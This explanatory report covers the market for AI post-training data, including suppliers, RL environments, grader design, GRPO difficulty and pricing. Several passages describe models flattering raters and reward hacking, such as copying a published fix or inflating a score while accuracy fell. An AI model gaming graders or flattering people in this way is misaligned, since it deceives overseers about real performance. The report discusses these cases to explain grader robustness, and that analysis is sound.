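# How suppliers of AI training data work without knowing what the data is for

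## Who sells training data to AI developers, and what each side does not know

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the developers), make some of it themselves and buy much of the rest from specialist firms (the suppliers). In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the public internet. Some developers then add mid-training, which uses selected code, mathematics and specialist texts. In post-training, the developer improves the model using far less data than in pre-training, much of it made for the purpose. Post-training has two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a test or another model scores the attempts, and training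 adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well.

The internet contains little of the data that post-training needs, so suppliers make it for AI developers. Suppliers often do not know what the developer will use the data for, and developers often cannot see how the supplier made it. Both sides therefore face what economists call information asymmetry, in which one side of a trade knows something relevant that the other does not. How much each side does not know varies from order to order.

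### From developer to contractor

In the simplest case, a developer orders, say, 5,000 legal questions with expert answers. A supplier finds lawyers, tells them what to write, checks their work and delivers the files. It pays the lawyers as contractors, by the hour or by the piece. Skilled contractors can earn a lot. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate to attorneys.

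The best-known American suppliers are Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake and Turing. Several started out in recruitment. *Feeding the machine*, Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field's December 2025 report for The Verge, describes how Mercor began in 2023 as a staffing agency for overseas software engineers. Mercor moved into data after Scale AI, then one of the few well-known suppliers, asked it for 1,200 engineers in early 2024. This history shows that suppliers also buy from each other. In China, an order may pass through two or three subcontractors before it reaches the person who does the work.

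AI developers also differ in how they buy data. At some, individual teams or researchers make their own deals, according to a column in The Information, while a central data team handles suppliers at OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe Google DeepMind's buying as decentralised and believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers of RL environments alone. Where teams buy separately, a supplier that learns one team's plans may know nothing about another's.

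### What developers buy

Preference data consists of human judgments about which of two or more model answers is better. The developer trains a second model to predict these judgments and uses those predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. ChatGPT got its conversational fluency this way. The signal is crude because a model can learn to please its raters by complimenting their questions instead of checking its facts.

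Worked examples are complete answers, usually with an explanation, which an expert writes for the model to imitate. They go mainly into supervised fine-tuning.

An RL environment is the software setting in which a model attempts tasks, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. A task pairs an instruction with a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores the result. For "fix this bug", the grader can run the software's tests. No such test exists for a legal memo or medical advice, so suppliers hire professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In one published example from OpenAI, the question is about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that one rubric can take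 ten hours or more. Copying websites is more routine. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

Records of real work show what people did on a computer while doing their jobs or using a product. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, lists prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each for some records of user behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a recording of a complete piece of work. At those prices, 10,000 of the behaviour records cost 10 to 30 million yuan. The founder of one profitable app company asked a friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend advised selling the app's data.

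Licensed archives are existing material that a developer pays for permission to use. Palazzolo's *An Ex-Executive of Scale AI is Taking On His Former Employer* mentions multi-million-dollar licensing deals, including one between OpenAI and the Associated Press. A news agency wrote its archive for readers before any developer asked for it, so not knowing the intended use affects the price it should ask but not the design of the product. For someone building an environment or writing a rubric, not knowing the use affects the product's design as well as its price.

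### The size of the market

Nobody publishes good statistics on how much AI developers spend on training data. Investors and people in the industry gave Dzieza and Field a rough figure of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it spent by about five companies. Even the revenue of a single large supplier is uncertain. *Feeding the machine* gives a reported $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

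The figures for Mercor are firmer. According to financial documents seen by The Information, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million investment at a $20 billion valuation and said the company's network included more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Far fewer work at any one time. Mercor's own figure was around 30,000 a week, according to an earlier article excerpted by beSpacific.

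These figures are gross revenue, and much of the money goes to contractors. Handshake, which built its business on helping students find jobs, now brings in about $1 billion a year from AI data. According to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), about $300 million of that remains after Handshake pays its experts.

The selling side is also concentrated. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of restricting sales to China, cites an industry count that gives four American companies more than 75% of the market. It also cites reporting that the six largest Chinese developers spend over $500 million a year with American suppliers. Mercor hopes to win more of that business and plans an office in Asia, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

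A supplier that depends on a few customers has less leverage to ask them questions. The Australian data company Appen once drew 80% of its revenue from five clients. Its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to under $130 million by late 2025. A supplier in that position has good reason to accept a vague order without questioning it.

### What a supplier may not know

A supplier's managers usually know the client's name, but its contractors usually do not. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that managers at Mercor spoke to one contractor only of "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. Subcontractors further down a chain can know just as little.

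The supplier itself is more likely to be unsure which stage of training the data is for. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, quote a founder who found it hard to say how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much they used them to generate examples for models to imitate. The use can also change after delivery. Kourabi and Patel describe developers keeping logs of models' attempts in purchased environments and using those logs in other stages, including mid-training. In such cases, the developer may not know every eventual use when it places the order.

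Suppliers also don't know how capable the current model is. In RL, a model learns from the difference between better and worse attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. A supplier can try its tasks on public models, but the model in training may be considerably stronger. A tax problem that no public model can solve could be trivial for it.

A supplier also cannot see what other training data a developer has. Every large developer buys from several suppliers and makes data of its own. A batch of 2,000 spreadsheet tasks on company accounts could be worth a great deal to a developer that has no similar tasks, but may add almost nothing, however good it is, if the developer already has 20,000 of them.

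Finally, the supplier may never hear how the data performed. A developer can measure this with an ablation, which compares one copy of a model trained with the data to another trained without it. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed insiders, reports that Chinese developers now run such tests supplier by supplier and permanently drop those whose data does badly. A dropped supplier may learn only that the orders have stopped. A repeat order is better news, but it is hard to interpret. Dagher describes developers who run experiments, find what the model still cannot do and return for more data to fill the gap. A procurement manager quoted by Huxiu said the company bought extra data because it had already approved the budget and the purchase was unlikely to make the results worse.

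How much a supplier knows depends on the order. The industry blogger seanzcai explains in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that some developers have their own environments and ask only for records of reasoning that meet a set specification. Their suppliers know the required format in detail but may know little about the software around it. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic has given some new suppliers tips on building environments. Huxiu reports that in China, suppliers who know procurement managers are among the first to hear what a developer will want next month, and can start looking for experts two weeks before their competitors.

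### What a developer may not know

A developer can tell little from the files it receives about how they were produced. An answer that reads like a doctor's work may come from a doctor, a student, or another company's model. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited by Huxiu, says that a few leading suppliers do employ experts, while many small ones sell almost entirely synthetic data, meaning model output, which a person has checked only quickly. Huxiu also describes suppliers that collect long chains of reasoning from leading models, tidy the format, and sell the result as a premium product.

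A developer that knows how the work was done may still not know who did it, because a supplier can win an order on the strength of its experts and then pass the job to a subcontractor. The developer also cannot tell from the files whether someone else already owns them, because a supplier can sell the same data twice without changing it. This matters most to a developer that has paid for an exclusive sale, after which the supplier may not sell the data to anyone else.

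*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two gaps in data markets generally: producers rarely know how others use their data or what it contributes to a model, and buyers are unsure of its origin, quality and biases. The paper's subject includes ordinary people from whom platforms collect data, and they have much less bargaining power than a company like Mercor. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues also have a reason to stress these gaps, because they propose a technical remedy. Still, the description fits the specialist trade quite well.

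The two gaps make each other worse. Huxiu reports that a batch one developer finds useful may be useless to another. A poor result could mean that the supplier was careless, or that careful work did not suit the developer's model and data mix. The developer cannot rule out carelessness without knowing more about how the data was made, and the supplier knows too little about the training run to argue that the data was a poor fit.

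### Adverse selection, moral hazard and Arrow's paradox

Adverse selection arises when a buyer cannot judge quality before the sale. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers do not. Suppose that careful legal tasks cost $1,000 each to make and are worth $1,500 to a developer, while careless ones cost $100 and are worth $200. If half the tasks on offer are of each kind and the developer cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most $850, the average value of a task. Careful suppliers cannot cover their costs, so they leave. Only careless tasks remain, and the price falls to $200 or less. The real market has not collapsed in this way, presumably because developers test what they buy and return to suppliers they trust. This may also help explain why a few firms hold so much of the market.

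Moral hazard arises when one side of a deal cannot observe what the other does afterwards. Huxiu, repeating a report by the technology outlet Guixingren, describes a Beijing developer that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers at 50 yuan each. The first contractor passed the job on at 30 yuan, the next at 12 to 15, and the students who did the work received between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item. The developer could usually check only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the subcontractors polished the first 5% and used a script to fill in the rest. A random check of 3,000 items would have found about 2,850 padded ones, so if the account is accurate, the inspectors must have looked mainly at the front of the batch or failed to recognise padding. Again the developer lacked information, this time about the suppliers' effort. Suppliers can face moral hazard too, because a developer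 that buys problems as a test could later train on them, and the supplier would have trouble finding out.

Arrow's paradox, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that a buyer cannot value information without seeing it, but has less reason to pay after seeing it. For example, if a supplier has 500 unusual chemistry problems, a developer cannot judge their worth without seeing any, but can copy them all if the supplier shows the full set. Suppliers therefore send samples. This is only a partial solution, because ten good problems may be enough to show a capable developer how to make the other 490.

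In Arrow's version, the buyer lacks information, and here the buyer is the developer. The supplier's ignorance of the intended use is a similar problem with the roles reversed. To get chemistry problems that suit its model, a developer would have to say where the model fails, and a supplier that also works for its rivals would keep that knowledge. Developers act on this worry. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, several of Meta's competitors largely stopped buying from Scale. Kourabi and Patel attribute this to a wish to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most.

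## Builders of reinforcement-learning environments: designing for a training run they cannot see

A company that builds an RL environment has to decide how hard to make the tasks and how strictly to grade them, usually without access to the model that will attempt them. The fullest public account of this work is a set of interviews by Barber and Denain. The 18 interviewees came from start-ups that build environments, leading AI developers, and newer, smaller AI developers. Nine were interviewed on calls and nine by text message or email. Four more people checked the findings but added nothing. The quotations are anonymous and nobody counted how common each practice is, so the interviews are better evidence of what people in the trade worry about than of typical figures.

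One founder could not say how customers used the company's environments, but an employee of an environment start-up said RL was the main use, with perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests as for benchmarking (testing models on a fixed set of tasks). A supplier with no other information should therefore design for RL, but the best guess also depends on the customer. Another founder said that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, because large-scale RL is hard to get working and adding examples to a fine-tuning set is easy.

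### What each use requires

An RL task has to produce both successes and failures. It also needs a grader that resists reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task's author intended. Interviewees gave the example of a coding model that searches for a published solution, or finds the fix in a later version of the code that the supplier left in the repository. Even rare cheating matters, because if the model cheats successfully in one attempt out of 50 and its honest attempts fail, training rewards the cheating and makes it more common.

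Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good attempt at a task. If a model succeeds once in 500 tries and somebody can recognise the success, the developer can keep that attempt and discard the rest. A weak grader or a person can make the selection. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said demand was growing for fine-tuning data on work in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Fine-tuning suits tasks where good attempts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

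A test needs tasks that the model has not trained on, since otherwise a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. A task that every current model fails is useless for RL but can be useful in a test, because it can show whether later models improve. The grader still has to be accurate, but a rare trick that fools it does less damage than in RL, because nobody is training the model to repeat the trick.

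Mechanize, which supplies software engineering tasks, describes its products as suitable for training models or measuring their capabilities. A task used to train a model cannot also measure that model's capabilities. If a supplier does not know that a developer bought 200 tasks as a test, it may later sell the same developer 2,000 close variants for training and spoil the test without either side noticing.

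The safest response to an unclear order is to meet the requirements of RL, but this takes a lot of work. A task takes one Mechanize engineer about a week, and most of that time goes into quality assurance, especially revising the grader until it is fair and consistent. If the customer only wanted one good attempt for a model to imitate, much of that work was unnecessary.

### Why group size matters

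Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, has the model make a group of attempts at each task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and one succeeds, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.125. The successful attempt gets a value of about +2.65 and each failed one about −0.38, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

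The chance of a useful group depends on the pass rate p, the share of the model's attempts at the task that succeed, and on the group size n. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and all succeed with probability pⁿ. The chance that a group contains at least one of each is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This assumes that attempts are independent and that the grader only gives a pass or a fail.

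| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 2%, a developer that makes 64 attempts at a task will usually learn something from it, while one that makes eight will learn nothing in about 85% of cases. The supplier may have delivered the same task to both, and it may not know how many attempts either one makes.

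*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to work out which tasks are too hard for a given group size. If a task counts as useful when at least half of its groups are mixed, the lowest useful pass rate is about 8% for groups of 8 and 1% for groups of 64. Doubling the group size roughly halves this minimum. The paper describes 8 and 16 as the usual sizes.

Published advice and the interviews differ on how hard tasks should be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of eight attempts by default, 16 for hard tasks and 32 only for developers with enormous computing power. It also recommends keeping only tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of only 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Both rules make sense for their group sizes. At a pass rate of 20%, 83% of groups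 of eight contain both successes and failures, and at 2%, 92% of groups of 128 do. But a supplier that followed the guide would throw away tasks that some of the interviewees wanted to buy.

The formula covers a single visit to a task. A developer that uses groups of eight but visits the task eight times makes 64 attempts and again has a 73% chance of getting at least one mixed group. Small groups are therefore a problem mainly for developers that give up on a task early. A developer that drops every task whose first eight attempts all fail would drop a task with a 2% success rate 85% of the time.

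The model also learns more from some mixed groups than from others. With raw pass-or-fail scores, the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is highest when p is 50%, and a task with a 2% pass rate gives about 8% of that maximum. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that GRPO reduces this gap by dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the size of a training step vary with the square root of p(1 − p). The same task then gives about 28% of the maximum. The value of a supplier's hardest tasks therefore also depends on how the developer scales its scores, which the supplier may not know either.

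A supplier can make hard tasks less dependent on group size by giving partial credit. If a bug fix has ten tests, an attempt that passes four can score higher than one that passes two, and the model can learn from the difference even though both attempts failed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, an account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, recommends partial credit when a model's scores are stuck at zero. But a more complicated score gives the model more to exploit. In one run, the score rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploited a score that combined several goals, Verma's remedy was to make the score depend on a correct answer. A supplier would have trouble correcting a score this way, because only the developer sees the training run.

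### When the buyer's model is stronger

Suppose a supplier tries three tasks on the best public model and finds pass rates of 30%, 3% and 0%. In groups of eight attempts, the 30% task produces both passes and failures 94% of the time, the 3% task 22% of the time, and the 0% task never. The supplier would probably consider the 30% task its best and might discard the 0% task as impossible.

Now suppose the developer's unreleased model passes these tasks 95%, 50% and 10% of the time. The task that looked best now gives a mixed group only 34% of the time. The 3% task is now nearly ideal because it does so 99% of the time, and the task the supplier might have discarded does so 57% of the time.

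Builders can also make tasks too hard. Some customers train open models weaker than the best public ones, and these models may have no chance at tasks that are just right for a leading model. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that companies that build products on top of AI models, such as the legal software company Harvey, now buy environments to train their own models. Mercor has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly newer developers. No single level of difficulty can suit every model trained on such a dataset.

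Even a supplier that knew the right difficulty at the start would not know it for long, because the pass rate changes during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends filtering the tasks again every 500 training steps. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as the model improves. Developers might discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. At that point, 94% of groups of eight attempts would still include both passes and failures, so the model could still learn from the task. Presumably it would learn more if developers used the same computing power on harder tasks.

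Mixing difficulties also makes sense for a supplier that does not know the buyer's model, because some of the tasks will probably be at the right level whatever the model can do. Many others, however, will be too easy or too hard at any given point in training.

People in the trade disagree about whether environments stay useful as models improve. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over*, an essay for Mechanize, that interactive environments do, much as a good game holds the interest of both beginners and experts. By contrast, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 conference talk by Sean Cai, who blogs as seanzcai, datasets lose value when the best models improve, because models may no longer learn much from examples that used to be difficult.

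The game comparison works best for environments that can hold many tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds, and the supplier can write harder ones when models master the first set. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy website copies once and reuse them for later models. A coding environment often contains only one task, such as fixing a bug, so there may be little left to reuse once a model can do it reliably.

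### How suppliers make up for what they do not know

Most suppliers start by running their tasks on public models and adjusting the difficulty. Mechanize tells job applicants that new engineers' most common mistake is underestimating current coding agents, and advises applicants to make their first idea ten times harder. Research experience is not essential for setting the difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, might judge the limits of current models better than an AI researcher.

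The usual rules of thumb use pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said the ideal task fails on the first attempt but succeeds once or twice in 16. That suggests a pass rate of about 6% to 12%, at which 40% to 66% of groups of eight attempts would be mixed. seanzcai accepts harder tasks. In his example, a model that solves no tasks on the first attempt but 30% of them within 30 attempts still has room to learn. If all those tasks were equally hard, each attempt would succeed about 1.2% of the time, and only 9% of groups of eight would be mixed, compared with 53% of groups of 64. The pass rates under the two rules differ by a factor of five or more, and nobody can say which rule is better without knowing the group size.

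It is also hard to estimate a task's difficulty from a few trial runs. One success in 64 attempts is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 0.04% to about 8%. Developers have the same problem. Luo and colleagues found that a pass rate measured over 8 or 16 attempts can fluctuate substantially even when the model has not changed, so they average it with earlier results.

Mechanize therefore attaches to each task both a pass rate and a detailed explanation of why the leading models fail, which its engineers write after reading many attempts. They look for failures that reveal a real weakness, such as ignoring a codebase's conventions or making an important design decision without consulting the people it affects. They reject failures caused by an unfair grader, such as one that requires a parameter name the model could not have known. The explanation is useful to the buyer even if the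 pass rate is wrong. For example, if models fail a task because they ignore codebase conventions, a developer that knows its unreleased model already follows them can skip the task without running it.

A pass rate of 0% is particularly hard to interpret, because the task may be too difficult for the model or impossible for anyone. Suppliers can check with a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the answer. If that person succeeds, the task is possible. A blind solve is cheap for a task that takes an hour, but the tasks that most need one are often the most expensive to check. Foody said that some of Mercor's tasks take people up to a month.

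Suppliers also have to check their graders without knowing how hard the developer will optimize against them. Mercor runs the model it wants to improve ten times on a task, scores the attempts, and has automated systems and people check the scores. This should catch common errors. But if a trick appears in 2% of attempts, a sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including it. In a training run that samples 64 attempts per task, the trick would be likely to appear the first time the task is used.

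Some suppliers train a model on their own data. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 of its tasks, using about $500,000 of computing power. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and it also improved on tests outside the dataset. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes a similar exercise, which the new supplier Reific reported in November 2026. After training on Reific's environments, an open model fully solved 39.5% of unseen tasks, up from 25.6%.

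These results are good evidence that the tasks can teach a model something, but much weaker evidence of what a leading developer would gain. A model that starts at 4.7% has a lot to learn about corporate law, while an unreleased model might start at 60% and have already trained on thousands of similar tasks. Mercor was already repeating its experiments on Kimi K3, a newer open model.

A failed experiment is hard to interpret. Verma tried to train a model with 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in whole repositories. Training first collapsed, then ran stably, but the model learned nothing. The tasks were too hard for that model, but a larger one might have learned from them. Small tests can also mislead. Verma's ranking of results on 36 examples changed when the test used 500. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers often check a delivery by eye or by trying it on a very small model, so the buyer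 may start with evidence no better than the supplier's.

Another approach is to hire people who have worked for the buyers. According to seanzcai, recent ex-researchers founded some of the environment start-ups that won contracts immediately. They know roughly how a training run works, including what group sizes are normal and how graders tend to fail, and they know whom to contact at the developers. Several people in the Chinese trade told Huxiu that connections were a supplier's real protection against competitors, and one way to have them was to have just left a leading developer. So it is unclear how much of the ex-researchers' success comes from better environments. Huxiu also reports that what Chinese developers want can change every month, so inside knowledge may soon be out of date.

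Suppliers can also influence what the developer wants. seanzcai argues that many researchers have money to explore different directions but do not yet know what data they need. A supplier can propose a project to them instead of guessing at the purpose of an order. If the researcher accepts, the supplier knows at least what the data should teach. In January 2026, seanzcai thought this approach worked best at OpenAI.

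Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate models' weaknesses. seanzcai describes large suppliers that create unrealistic tests and then sell data to improve scores on them. When a model does well, they make the test harder so that there still seems to be plenty to improve. Huxiu describes a similar business in China, where some companies join unrelated tasks into one very long task just to lower the success rate. Suppliers can easily fool a buyer in a field it does not know. An AI researcher who would probably notice an absurd programming task may miss an absurd legal one.

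### The shift to raw data

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by buying raw data and building the environments itself, since it knows its own model and group size and is best placed to set the difficulty. seanzcai wrote in January 2026 that many leading developers had moved in this direction because environments from newer suppliers were persistently poor. By raw data he meant records that stay close to real work, such as a recording of an accountant's screen or the history of a software project. He described Anthropic as mainly buying raw data but seeking exclusive rights when a supplier came up with a new kind of environment.

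Kourabi and Patel describe one example from software, SWE-rebench, a public project that turns past code changes on GitHub into tasks. It starts with about 450,000 proposed changes. A language model works out how to install each program, and then the system runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after it, and the fix must not break anything else. Only 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the starting number, pass all the filters. The method proves that a solution exists, but not that the instructions are clear enough for someone else to find it.

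The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Private code is more attractive because other developers cannot get it. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to turn their code into environments.

Legal or medical work is harder to convert, because a recording of a lawyer drafting a contract does not come with a rubric. The supplier also still needs to know something about the intended use, because it has to decide what to record and may be unable to add missing details later. seanzcai reports that some researchers want recordings that show individual keystrokes, along with reliable notes on what the worker was trying to do. A supplier that saved only the finished documents could not provide these.

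Developers are also bringing more of the work in-house. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". This lets developers avoid the supplier's profit margin and keep their priorities confidential. They may also know the subject better, especially if the task is AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo saw little to protect the start-ups from competition and thought their best period might soon be over.

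Later accounts suggest that developers still buy plenty of finished tasks. In the Sequoia Capital talk, from mid-2026, Foody said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, and that customers most commonly paid by the task. New companies are still entering the market, including Reific in November. Both seanzcai and Foody have a commercial interest in what developers buy. seanzcai advises suppliers on collecting more realistic data, and Foody's company makes most of its money from the kind of work that a shift to raw data would threaten.

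Their accounts are compatible if developers have lost patience with small, new suppliers while ordering more from the largest ones. That would be hard on most environment builders. According to Kourabi and Patel, almost all of them in early 2026 were young companies with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Such a company could lose at least a third of its main customers if one developer decided to build its own environments.

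## What a task is worth: Mechanize's estimate and a formal model of selling data

A supplier usually knows what a task costs to make, but the developer can better judge what it is worth in training. The price has to fall between the two, and a supplier that knows only the cost tends to start from it. Huxiu reports that quotes for expert data depend largely on what the experts normally earn and how long the job will take. The supplier may also have to write the scoring criteria, build the environment and check for errors. If a lawyer who earns $400 an hour spends ten hours on a rubric, the task has cost $4,000 before the supplier pays anyone else.

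### Reported prices

Most of the public price figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews from around the beginning of 2026. Several interviewees put the usual price of an RL task at $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000, which one founder called "rare but possible". Contracts often came to six or seven figures per quarter.

The price of an environment depends on how faithful the copy is. A simple website copy costs about $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. andersonbcdefg writes in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that leading developers regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of the project tracker Linear and the customer database Salesforce. Many tasks can share one environment, so a $300,000 copy that supports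 300 tasks adds only $1,000 to the cost of each.

Raw records can be just as expensive. The Chinese outlet 财闻 reported that in August 2026 Mercor was looking for start-ups that had failed or been sold, to buy their code, emails, chat logs and recorded video meetings. The quoted prices reached hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The lawyer's $4,000 rubric costs more than developers usually pay for a task. The supplier can still make money if the lawyer works faster, the developer pays an unusually high price, or more than one developer buys the task. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, said in an article carried by Huxiu that suppliers design some datasets with a single developer for its sole use. They can sell others to several customers, which spreads the cost of the experts, software and checking.

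### What the exclusive premium implies

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs roughly four to five times as much as an ordinary one. The supplier pays to make the data once in either case, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the choice depends on how many buyers it could find. Suppose a task sells for $1,000 without exclusivity and $4,500 with it. The exclusive sale brings in more than three ordinary sales ($3,000) but less than six ($6,000). A supplier therefore earns more from exclusivity only if it would otherwise sell to fewer than about four or five buyers.

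Most environment companies have at most three main customers, which is well below that number, and Kourabi and Patel report that most of them sell under exclusive contracts. If exclusivity brings a premium of four to five times, selling exclusively is the sensible choice for a company with three customers, even if all three would have bought the same tasks.

An exclusive sale is also more attractive when finding other buyers takes time, because tasks can lose value as models improve. Suppose a supplier finds one new buyer each quarter but has to cut the price by 30% each time. The first sale brings in $1,000, the second $700 and the third $490. However many buyers the supplier finds, the total never exceeds about $3,330, which is less than the price of an exclusive sale.

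Deciding whether to sell exclusively is harder for a supplier with more potential customers. About five companies account for most spending on training data, so a supplier that could sell to all of them would earn roughly the same whether or not it agreed to exclusivity. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers, which could make refusing exclusivity more profitable. But according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), there is no separate figure for their spending on RL environments, so it is unclear how many of them would want a particular set of tasks.

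The supplier also cannot easily tell whether the usual premium is enough. A developer that pays $4,500 instead of $1,000 must value keeping the task from its rivals at $3,500 or more. It might value this far more if the task addresses a weakness it has just found in its own model and expects its rivals to share. A supplier that does not know about the weakness will probably ask for only the usual premium.

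The supplier also can't expect to make up the difference by selling a customer more data of the same kind. Huxiu reports that a developer may buy 100,000 items and turn them into 300,000 by varying them. Once a supplier has covered one branch of law for a customer, it has to find another for the next order.

### Mechanize's estimate

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay for Mechanize, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated what a task is worth to a developer by calculating how much computation the developer uses to train on it. They measured the computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

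Mechanize's essay puts the cost of training at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. The essay treats lost sales as the real cost of training because a developer cannot serve customers with chips it is using for training.

An attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, took about 20,000 tokens on average. In Mechanize's experience, the tasks that leading developers used already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that attempts were becoming five times longer each year, so the essay assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. One attempt would then cost $7.50. With 64 attempts, as DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, a task would cost $480 per training run. The essay assumed that a developer would use each task five times across its research and production runs, for a total of $2,400.

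The $2,400 was therefore a forecast for August 2026. Barber and Denain quote it as what developers already spend, but the same calculation with the 100,000 tokens typical in August 2025 gives $480, which the essay rounds to $500.

Other assumptions change the result much more:

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts per run | Times used | Computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 64 | 5 | $2,400 |
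| 100,000 | 64 | 5 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 16 | 1 | $120 |
| 100,000 | 64 | 1 | $96 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 1 | $24 |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, and the supplier has little way of knowing which is most accurate. It can measure the length of an attempt by a public model, but the developer's own model may reason for much longer. The developer chooses how many attempts to make, and may not have decided how often it will reuse the task. Mechanize says it sells environments and does not train models directly, so it too had to estimate these numbers from outside.

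The cost per token is also uncertain. The price of Grok 4 included a profit margin, so it equals what a developer gives up only if customers would have bought the extra computing time. If the true cost were a third as high, the range in the table would be $8 to $800.

Other estimates are very different. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that training on a hard software task might take $10 to $1,000 of computation. A commenter thought this was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, which could put the upper end as high as $100,000.

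### Should task prices rise with computation?

Erdil and colleagues used their estimate to argue that developers should pay more for tasks. With a fixed budget, a developer can buy a few carefully made tasks or many cheap ones that programs can generate. They reasoned that if a developer is going to spend $2,400 on computation for each task, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on the task itself.

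The argument is convincing if the figure of $2,400 is right. Including computation, a $100 task then costs the developer $2,500 and a $1,000 task costs $3,400, so the expensive task is the better buy if it teaches the model at least 36% more. If computation costs only $24, the totals are $124 and $1,024, and the expensive task would have to teach the model more than eight times as much. A supplier deciding whether to spend another three days improving a grader could reach opposite conclusions from the two computation figures, and only the developer knows which is more accurate.

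Even if computation is expensive, a developer could avoid wasting $2,400 on every bad task by first making eight attempts, for $60, and discarding the task if it is clearly too easy or too hard. This would not protect it against a grader that the model later learns to trick, because the trick may not appear in those attempts. Mechanize's argument is therefore stronger for careful grading than for well-judged difficulty.

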